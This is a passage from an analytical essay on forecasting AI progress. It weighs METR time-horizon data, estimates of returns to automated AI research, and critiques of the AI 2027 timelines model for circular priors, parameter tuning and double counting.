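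The ECI had risen in a straight line since September 2024, which is mild evidence for two straight lines over the gentle superexponential curve described above. If 5 ECI points keep corresponding to one doubling of the horizon, the curve implies that the ECI's growth should have risen from about 13 points a year in September 2024 to 17 two years later, but Epoch AI estimates a steady 14. This evidence holds only while the conversion does, and Lifland expects the conversion to fail as horizons get longer, so the ECI can't settle his disagreement with Hilton.

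Results from unreleased models suggest that the trend may have steepened again. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, and a range of 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall estimate of the acceleration. METR cautioned that growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check.

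Even the lowest of these values means a steeper trend. But the ratio compares two average rates, so a single jump in late 2025 could produce the same number as a continuous acceleration. Only continuous acceleration would justify a superexponential curve.

In mathematics, the apparent shape of the trend depends on when an AI counts as having mastered a type of problem. Noam Brown describes horizons growing tenfold a year before a sudden leap. A commenter on Hilton's post instead dated the one-minute, ten-minute and 100-minute horizons by when a model first solved about 83% of the problems, which gives September 2024, December 2024 and July 2025. The first tenfold gain then took three months and the second took seven, so the doubling time lengthened. The commenter put AI's success rate on the hardest famous problems at only about 20%, so the latest leap would not yet count by the 83% standard.

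### Measuring long horizons

METR has had trouble measuring the range where the curve families separate. In May 2026, it warned on its time-horizon page that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The suite METR described in March contained about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For a model near the end of that range, the estimated time horizon depends heavily on the fitted curve. In one check, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was better than its real performance, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

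Earlier horizon estimates had similar problems because they relied on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. According to the essay, there were only 14 samples in the range that mattered most.

Horizons at 80% reliability are even less certain. For one late-2025 model, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 5 minutes for a task drawn at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. Under his linear path, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 by the first measure and in October 2030 by the second.

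*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. New tasks matter more, since the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed its task suite in January 2026.

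An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it can look like a bend in the trend. A statistician who works with METR noted under Moss's post that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks, so METR had to estimate the lengths of the rest. A METR researcher has warned that such estimates could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. METR thinks that correcting for noise might lower the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

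Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, but the published value for the newest model is too high and the correct value is 30% lower. The chart then shows 11.4 hours instead of 8, and the latest doubling time appears to be 2.6 months. Measurement error could also hide some acceleration. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

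Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are similarly difficult, which may explain part of the earlier steepening. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was almost an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed most of that range between those dates. If this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, horizons rose about sixfold in the next nine months, which suggests that the underlying ability really was improving faster.

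### What the data exclude and what they leave to the prior

The measurements do rule out some forecasts. Since 2024, time horizons on the kind of task METR uses have doubled much faster than every seven months, and a ceiling of a few hours on those horizons is no longer credible. If the trend is exponential, the data also narrow its slope. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

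The data provide far less evidence about which family of curves to choose. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared exponential and hyperbolic fits to METR's 50% horizons, with a penalty for the hyperbola's extra parameter. From equal starting weights, the exponential ended with 55% and the hyperbola with 45%. Treated as a rough Bayes factor, this result would lower a 5% prior on superexponential growth to 4.1%, and a 90% prior to 88%.

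The same analysis measured the longest task at which AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. On that measure, the hyperbola got 99%, enough to raise a 5% prior to 84%. But this horizon becomes infinite as soon as AI beats the testers at every length, which is much easier than succeeding half the time at every length. The result also depends on few data points, and METR considers its testers poorly motivated on long tasks. The result therefore doesn't justify raising the weight on superexponential growth for the 50% horizon.

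More data will help only if METR can measure long enough tasks. Starting from a 16-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time, an exponential and a curve with d = 0.9 take about 18 months to differ by slightly more than a factor of two, which is the usual error on a single model. By then, the horizons are about 360 and 820 hours. METR's updated suite includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their human completion times as estimates. An error of a factor of two in those estimates would be about as large as the difference between the curves.

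## Whether the feedback is strong enough to favour acceleration

The horizon data don't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential, so the choice depends mostly on the forecaster's prior. One way to set that prior is to estimate how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research. Above a certain threshold, this feedback makes progress accelerate even with a fixed number of people and chips. Researchers have estimated its strength from past software progress and from how much AI already helps the companies that build it. Most estimates are fairly close to the threshold, and most of their ranges include it.

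### Estimates of r from past software progress

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Tadepalli lists the main published estimates of r, two of which come from Ho and Whitfill's Epoch AI article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Study | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
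| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort. This measure leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision.

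Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They put staff at one-third of research spending and computing power at two-thirds, and with those weights the combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is 0.96. This measure leaves out research done outside OpenAI. If that research grew more slowly, as they think likely, the true r is higher.

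Counting computing power as an input changes the test as well as the estimate, because only labour can grow when the stock of chips is fixed. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, Ho and Whitfill calculate that r must be divided by three before it is compared with 1. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range is only 1.07. This correction affects the result more than the choice of field does.

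Chan and colleagues identify errors that could bias estimates of r in either direction. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some improvements, including the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the measured software progress may therefore be due to extra chips, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

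### Two conditions that both have to hold

Tadepalli's calculation from October 2026 replaces r with separate returns for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1.

For capability, he starts from METR's finding that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining research work. He measures effort by research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The median in his simulations is lower, at 2.01, partly because the ranges for some inputs extend further below their baseline values than above them.

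The efficiency returns are only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. They depend on how fast the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of a 3.2-fold improvement a year, for openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions. The other half goes to three estimates based on the computing power needed for training. One of these includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, and puts the gain at 9% a year. The efficiency returns would be about 0.1 using that estimate alone and 1.36 using the science-test estimate alone.

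He then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. He counts a draw as an explosion when both conditions hold, which happened in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

In this model, the growth rate of METR's horizon accounts for almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, because faster growth raises the returns that are already comfortably high. A steeper METR chart is therefore weak evidence for self-sustaining acceleration.

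### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments are essential, millions of AI researchers could end up waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They estimated this elasticity of substitution, σ, from 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, comparing changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and whether growth accelerates depends on r. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research however many AI researchers there are, unless new ideas get easier to find.

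The estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when the input was all research computing power, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when the input was the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The same records can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much per employee. Labour and computing power then look easy to substitute, with a σ of about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest models have also become six times bigger. It can run only as many full-scale experiments per employee as before, and each costs three times as much relative to wages. The company has not replaced any experiments with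 labour despite the higher price, so σ is zero.

Neither version is clearly right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. The second relies on a rough assumption that research always uses one-third as much computing power as training. This fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a gap this large suggests that outsiders know little about how the ratio has changed.

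Even if σ is below 1, research could speed up greatly before computing power limits it. Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour on today's chips makes software progress about 30 times faster. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the same formula gives about 32 times for a σ of 0.83, but only three times for 0.61. Epoch AI, quoted by Forethought, says it knows of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both inputs.

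### How much AI already speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) estimated how much one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself. They took r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power had each roughly tripled every year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that tripling effective compute adds about 7 ECI points. With staff and chips fixed, those 7 points would have to triple research effort for efficiency to triple again just as quickly, which is a gain of roughly 15% per point.

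They put the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

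The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% productivity gain per point. That 9% is also an average over more than a year. If staff were 20% more productive after the first 8 points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last 8 points would have added about 16%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

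AI companies report rapid automation of their own work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI did largely on its own, with only general human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

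All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures research output. If every kind of work is needed in fixed proportions and supervision takes no time, handing 26% of the work to AI lets the same staff do only 35% more research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase also suggests that some of the speed-up comes from using more computing power, so the speed-up may be real but not self-sustaining.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability returns. The share of work that AI did not lead fell from 99% to 74% in five months. If that rate of decline continued, and software accounted for 46% of it, his formula would give capability returns of about 1 instead of 3.45. The data cover only five months at one company, and AI may be able to lead more work than the company lets it. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories but published only overall shares,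 so outsiders can't redo the calculation properly. Still, the capability condition may be less likely to hold than his baseline suggests.

METR's measured 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic contrasts with the slow progress that Naam sees on real work at OpenAI. The speed-up is consistent with a strong feedback loop, but also with a single useful improvement in AI assistance. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether each further gain in AI brings a larger speed-up than the last, with staff and chips held fixed.

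### From 49% to a prior weight

Tadepalli warns that his 49% is the share of draws that produced an explosion, from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, and not the probability of one. Even if a forecaster accepts it as a probability, it doesn't give her a prior weight on superexponential growth to 2030, which is a different event from an explosion.

His conditions concern the very long run, so a draw counts as an explosion even if the weaker returns are only just above 1. Suppose they are 1.07 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. By the time the technology level A has grown 1,000-fold, its growth rate is only 27% higher, so the trend would still look exponential. With returns of 1.6, the growth rate would be about eight times its starting value. The forecaster therefore needs the probability that returns are well above 1, which is lower than 49%.

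Tadepalli also holds human labour and computing power fixed, but both will probably grow before 2030, which makes some acceleration possible even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.8. If humans do the research and their effort grows at a rate n, software efficiency settles at a growth rate of 0.8n. If AI takes over the research and computing power grows at the same rate n, efficiency growth eventually settles at rn/(1 − r), or 4n. Growth is superexponential while the rate rises from 0.8n to 4n, and exponential before and after. But Tadepalli leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent acceleration even when both of his conditions hold.

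His model has no start date either. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress will be ten times faster about 1.5 years after full automation. Their calculation uses λ = 1.40, so doubling research effort more than doubles the speed of progress. With the same r but λ = 0.6, meaning researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. If full automation came in 2029, little of the acceleration might be visible by the end of 2030.

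The table shows how a forecaster could combine these considerations for the trend in effective compute. All the percentages are hypothetical, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Assumption | Cautious | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both returns are well above 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Computing power does not hold research back before 2031 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| AI does nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
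| **Visible self-sustaining acceleration by the end of 2030** | **2%** | **11%** | **25%** |

She then has to add other causes of acceleration, such as partial automation combined with growing computing power. If she thinks these have a 20% chance of bending the trend upward in cases where self-sustaining acceleration doesn't, her total weight on superexponential growth is 22%, 28% or 40%. For METR's time horizon, she also has to allow for Lifland's argument that horizons become easier to double as they get longer, which doesn't depend on automated research.

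A METR survey from August 2025 included a question closer to the one she needs to answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert saw a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) saw an 8% chance. The question specifies a date and the size of the acceleration, so the answers are more useful for a prior than the 49%. But they predate most of the automation that AI companies reported in 2026, and a smaller acceleration would still count as superexponential growth.

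### The measurement that would narrow the dispute most

In Tadepalli's model, the most useful input to learn is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

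Measuring the efficiency returns well would require AI companies to disclose how much computing power their leading models need to reach a fixed level of performance, and how this changes over time. Falling prices are a poor substitute, because they also reflect cheaper chips, commercial decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. Companies would also need to report how fast their research effort is growing, since the returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

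The 45% covers only the uncertainty within Tadepalli's model, which leaves out experiments. For a forecaster who mainly doubts that AI labour can replace computing power, better evidence on σ could be more useful. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, r would need little correction for a fixed supply of chips. If it would achieve almost nothing, more efficient AI researchers would do little to accelerate progress until companies had more chips for their experiments.

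## How a prior can restate the forecaster's conclusion

Until someone properly measures the strength of the feedback, forecasters have to rely on judgement. That is reasonable, but a forecaster can build her conclusion into the prior, run a model, and get the same conclusion back with a date and a confidence interval. The output then looks like evidence for what she already believed.

The AI 2027 timelines model is a good case for studying this problem because its makers published the code, critics examined it in detail, and the makers replied at length.

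### When influence becomes circularity

A prior can have a large effect on a forecast without being circular. Suppose a forecaster gives superexponential growth a prior of 60% because of evidence about the returns to research. The horizon data barely favour either family, so her posterior is also about 60%. Her reasoning isn't circular, because the prior came from evidence other than the horizons and she would change it if that evidence changed.

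A forecaster's prior on trend shape would be circular if she based it on the outcome she is trying to forecast. For example, someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 can infer that the trend must bend upward before then. If she then extends the bent trend and finds that superintelligence arrives by 2030, she has learned nothing. To check for this, she can ask what reasons she would still have for the prior if she had no opinion about the outcome.

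Tuning is harder to spot. A forecaster tries several defensible parameter values and stops when the model gives a date she finds reasonable. She has tuned the model to her conclusion if she would have rejected the same values had they given a date ten years later.

A prior can also be so rigid that no plausible data would move the forecast. This happens when a forecaster gives a curve family zero weight, or when she reads every fast result as acceleration and every slow one as noise. She should be able to name a result that could appear in the next year or two and would change her mind.

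### A forecast that hardly depends on the starting point

In the superexponential version of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, the time horizon becomes infinite after

T₀ / (1 − d)

where T₀ is the time the first doubling takes. With T₀ = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, that is 45 months. In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model and pointed out what is missing from this formula. It contains neither the horizon that AI has today nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Even a required horizon of a trillion years would arrive within 45 months.

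The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from different starting points to 10 work-years, Lifland's median requirement. The first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months if d = 0.9 | Months if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.3 | 33 | 55 |
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 | 234 |

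Shortening the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays the exponential forecast by more than 13 years but the superexponential one by only eight months.

The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of disagreement about the target. Jurkovic thought that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 1.5 months, while Lifland's figure was 10 years, roughly 80 times as long. Their dates are less than eight months apart on this curve, but would be 28 months apart on an exponential with the same first doubling time.

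Another critic ran the full model from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, because more than half of the simulations used exponential or subexponential growth, but the most likely date hardly moved. As thezvi notes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025, which is absurd for an AI that can only do 15-nanosecond tasks. Lifland first defended the result by pointing to the later median, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

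### The reply: shift the whole curve

In its later response, the AI Futures Project argued that the test lowered the starting horizon but wrongly left the doubling time unchanged. If growth is superexponential because long tasks share skills, the doubling time depends on the horizon AI has reached, not on the date. An AI with a much shorter horizon should therefore have a much longer doubling time. Lowering the starting horizon should move the entire curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

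This matters a great deal in the nanosecond case. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes, and each takes 11% longer than the one after it. The first would take more than 16 years, and all of them together would take about 159 years. The shifted curve therefore yields a sensible answer to the critics' question.

thezvi defends the model in a similar way. The probability of superexponential growth was a judgement about the years after 2025, when horizons were already minutes long and AI was beginning to help with research. Nobody had meant it to apply to a world of nanosecond horizons. He agrees that anyone who wanted to start the model lower would have to stop the acceleration from beginning until horizons reached at least a few minutes.

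The reply is convincing about the thought experiment, but it doesn't change the 45-month figure. The horizon was about 15 minutes in early 2025, so no shift is needed, and the date of the singularity still depends only on T₀ and d. Lifland and Jurkovic had data on T₀, though not enough to estimate it precisely. Their 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts the singularity between 25 and 90 months away. They chose d by judgement. A value of 0.85 would have given 30 months and 0.95 would have given 90, but the first version included no uncertainty in d. Lifland added a range in his May 2025 revision.

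One part of the output does repeat a premise. Lifland wants the formula to have a singularity because of the argument from infinite horizons, so when the model produces an infinite horizon, that is no further evidence that horizons will become infinite. The date isn't assumed in this way, because the argument doesn't determine d.

The choice of formula matters even if growth is certain to be superexponential. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 80% horizons, and both matched the data about equally well. One was the project's own type of curve, with d at about 0.92, and its horizon became infinite by 2030. The other had no singularity, and its horizon reached only a few months of work by then. A forecaster who considers only the first curve has already assumed a singularity, as Moss did in the fit whose singularity date barely moved from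 its prior.

### What the corrections changed

The critique also led to the discovery of a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI doing research. In the median case, research started out 1.1 times as fast as without AI and would be 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Lifland meant to interpolate on a log scale between the increases over the no-AI speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which would make research 1.87 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder. The code interpolated between 1.1 and 8.5 instead, which gave 3.06. Extended back in time, the code's calculation also implied that AI had once slowed research down.

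Fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. After Lifland made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller changes of his own, his median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 and called changes of this size normal for such an uncertain subject.

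These corrections are evidence that the model could do more than restate what its makers believed. Lifland could have kept the 2027 date by lowering d a little to offset the bug fix, but he let the date move by 27 months. He also said that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his own estimate to 2028 in significant part because of the model.

The date moved because of changes to code and assumptions, not because of new measurements of AI. This shows how much the original date depended on how the model was built.

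The same is true of d in the project's December 2025 model. A reader of titotal's critique set d to 1 and reported that the automated coder arrived only in 2042. Someone who accepts everything in that model except the conceptual case for d below 1 should therefore expect a far later date than someone who accepts it all. This is a very strong influence for one parameter, but it is legitimate if the reasons for setting d to 0.92 don't depend on the resulting date.

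### Tuning the parameters to a date

A simple calculation shows how much freedom a forecaster has. In METR's data, GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 57 months later, had one of 15 minutes. For each pair of T₀ and d, the table shows how long this growth should have taken if the curve were right, and how much longer the curve takes to reach 10 work-years. Neither figure includes any speed-up from automated research.

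| First doubling from 15 minutes (months) | d | Implied months from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast months to 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 119 | 24 |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 69 | 37 |
| 4.5 | 0.93 | 58 | 45 |
| 5.5 | 0.97 | 56 | 72 |
| 6.5 | 1 | 57 | 106 |

A forecaster who wanted to predict a superhuman coder in early 2027 could set d = 0.82, but that curve implies that the past growth took almost ten years, about twice as long as it did. So the record rules out some tuning. But the last three rows all match the record closely, and their forecasts range from under four years to almost nine. If a forecaster tries all three and publishes the one nearest to what she expected, the model has added nothing to her expectation.

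Even this check is weak. The AI Futures Project doubts that the 2-second figure for GPT-3 is meaningful, because METR measured such short horizons with a different kind of task. It also warns that a single noisy trend should not constrain the forecast too tightly. After the bug fix, the model's superexponential curve fitted the past better than before, but the project attributes much of that to luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. This is reassuring in one respect, because it means the fit wasn't the result of tuning.

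More parameters give a forecaster more freedom. titotal counted nine parameters in the simpler of the AI Futures Project's two methods, against data on 11 AI models. To illustrate this freedom, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, but endorsed none of them. Their predicted arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit, but replied that leaving important influences out of a model doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the forecaster would then adjust the result by intuition, where nobody else can see it.

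In the online discussion of the critique, one commenter said the technical details looked like free parameters that the forecasters had adjusted to suit their intuitions. Lifland answered that he had tried not to do this but "probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

The AI 2027 forecasters openly chose one curve to fit their scenario. A graph on their website showed time horizons growing along a curve in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. The forecasters had drawn this simplified curve themselves rather than generating it with their timelines model, and had set it to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story, March 2027. When new AI models landed close to the curve, members of the team presented this as tentative support for their prediction.

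titotal objected that the curve was not the model's forecast, and the project apologised. It added that the model's own typical path to March 2027 was lower in 2025, so the new AI models would have looked even more impressive next to it. This seems right, but the project also accepts that the new results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling. They said little about whether the doublings were getting shorter. A 15% reduction chosen to reach a given month gets no support from data that an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time would fit as well.

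Lifland later estimated d in a way that made tuning harder. He judged how much harder some doublings of the horizon are than others, without knowing what his answers implied for d. Comparing growth from 1 to 4 hours with growth from 1 to 4 weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a constant d of 0.7 would produce a singularity after only 15 months. Lifland chose a median of 0.92 for the new model, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly, so his adjustment made the forecast later. Both estimates still depend on his general view that long tasks share skills, and not knowing the implied d could not remove that influence.

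Another participant in the discussion offered a different defence, saying that the forecasters began with general arguments that AI might soon transform the world and wrote down scenarios that seemed to follow. On this account, they used the model to check that the scenarios didn't depart wildly from existing trends, and never derived their views from it.

This is a reasonable use of a model, but passing the check provides little evidence when so many scenarios would pass. Suppose a forecaster gives a scenario a probability of 20%. She expects to find plausible parameters for it 95% of the time if it will happen and 80% of the time if it won't. Finding them raises her probability only to 23%. A reader who mistakes the model for an independent forecast of the same date would raise their own probability much more.

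### Counting the same evidence twice

titotal and other critics also suspected that the model counted acceleration twice. It had a superexponential base curve and then a speed-up from AI doing research on top. Even the simulations labelled "exponential" accelerated over time once the model had added the speed-up. The 45% weight on superexponential growth was therefore never the total weight on acceleration, although many readers could have taken it for that.

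The AI Futures Project answers that the base curve concerns how much effective compute each doubling needs, not how fast effective compute grows. thezvi accepts the same distinction. The conceptual arguments for d below 1 would apply even if humans did all the research. This is a good answer for those arguments, since neither assumes the speed-up.

Lifland and Jurkovic's empirical reason for expecting superexponential growth was that the doubling time had recently halved. If AI assistance had caused the halving, it would have been evidence for the research speed-up, not for the base curve. This was a small problem at the time, because the project and its collaborators estimate that AI made research only about 9% faster when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, which is about an eighth of a halving on a log scale. The problem is bigger for the steeper trend at Anthropic since late 2025, because AI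 was doing much more of the company's research by then. A forecaster who uses that trend to justify a lower d can't also attribute all of it to automation.

The model contained one clear case of double counting, which the AI Futures Project found itself. The model measured progress in units of what researchers achieved in a month of 2024, then multiplied research speed by 1.1 to account for AI assistance. But researchers in 2024 were already using AI, which the project estimates made them 3–8% faster. If the average speedup was 5%, about half of the 10% gain was already in the baseline, and the correct multiplier was about 1.05.

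The error from counting AI assistance twice grows with the amount of assistance. Suppose horizons double every four months while AI makes research 50% faster. A forecaster who divides the four months by 1.5 gets a doubling time of 2.7 months, but the four-month trend already includes that speedup. Only a further increase in assistance should shorten the doubling time.

A forecaster can make the same error with rising investment. Horizons have doubled about every four months while spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the four-month trend already reflects that growth in spending. If she extends the trend and then shortens the doubling time because AI companies will attract more money, she counts that growth twice. For example, if effective compute has grown tenfold a year and she multiplies this by another 2.5, she gets 25-fold growth and a doubling time of 2.9 months.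 Investment would speed up the trend only if it started to grow faster than 2.5-fold a year.

Forecasters can also count the same data twice, first when choosing a prior and again when updating it. Suppose a forecaster would give superexponential growth a 20% probability on theory alone, and the recent steepening of the trend favours it by 2 to 1. Her posterior should be 33%. But if she has already set her "prior" at 33% because of the steepening, and then applies the Bayes factor of 2 to the same measurements, she ends up at 50%. This mistake is easy to make because no single step looks wrong and most forecasters have seen METR's chart long before they write down a prior.

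In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic risked counting the same evidence twice, because the recent fall in the doubling time influenced both their T₀ of 4.5 months and their weight on superexponential growth. A permanent move to a faster exponential would explain the fall without d being below 1. The AI Futures Project now calls the recent speed-up weak evidence about the trend's shape and relies on the conceptual arguments, which largely removes the double counting. The weight on superexponential growth therefore depends almost entirely on how good those arguments are.

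### The same tests for sceptical priors

Forecasters who expect slower growth can make all of these mistakes too. titotal argued that the model should use the long-term doubling time because the recent one might be a temporary bump. thezvi replied that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. The forecast is supposed to establish, among other things, whether progress has a normal rate that it returns to after each bump. The trend might have returned to its old rate, continued at the new one or kept accelerating, and he thinks forecasters should be very uncertain about which.

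This objection is weaker against a forecaster who explains the bump than against one who merely says that exponentials are normal, which assumes the shape of the curve. Hilton, for example, explains the bump by reinforcement learning, and later data can test that claim about training methods.

Hilton's cap of 5% on superexponential fits, used as a starting weight, also leaves room for learning within a few years. Suppose METR's usual error of a factor of two is a 95% interval, and the true curve has pulled ahead of the exponential by a factor of two. One measurement would then typically favour the true curve by about 7 to 1, raising its weight from 5% to 27%. A second would raise it to 72% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because METR gives different AI models the same tasks, so more measurements might be necessary. The reasoning would become circular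 if the forecaster explained away each new acceleration as another bump and went back to 5% every time.

A ceiling just above today's level has a different weakness, which is that the forecaster can keep raising it. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and a forecaster is certain that the ceiling lies between 16 and 32 hours. Her forecast of at most one more doubling restates her premise. Data can refute it quickly, since a trend that doubles every four months would pass 32 hours after four months. But if she then moves the ceiling to between 32 and 64 hours, and later to between 64 and 128, she will keep predicting an imminent plateau for as long as growth continues, even though the data have refuted each earlier ceiling.

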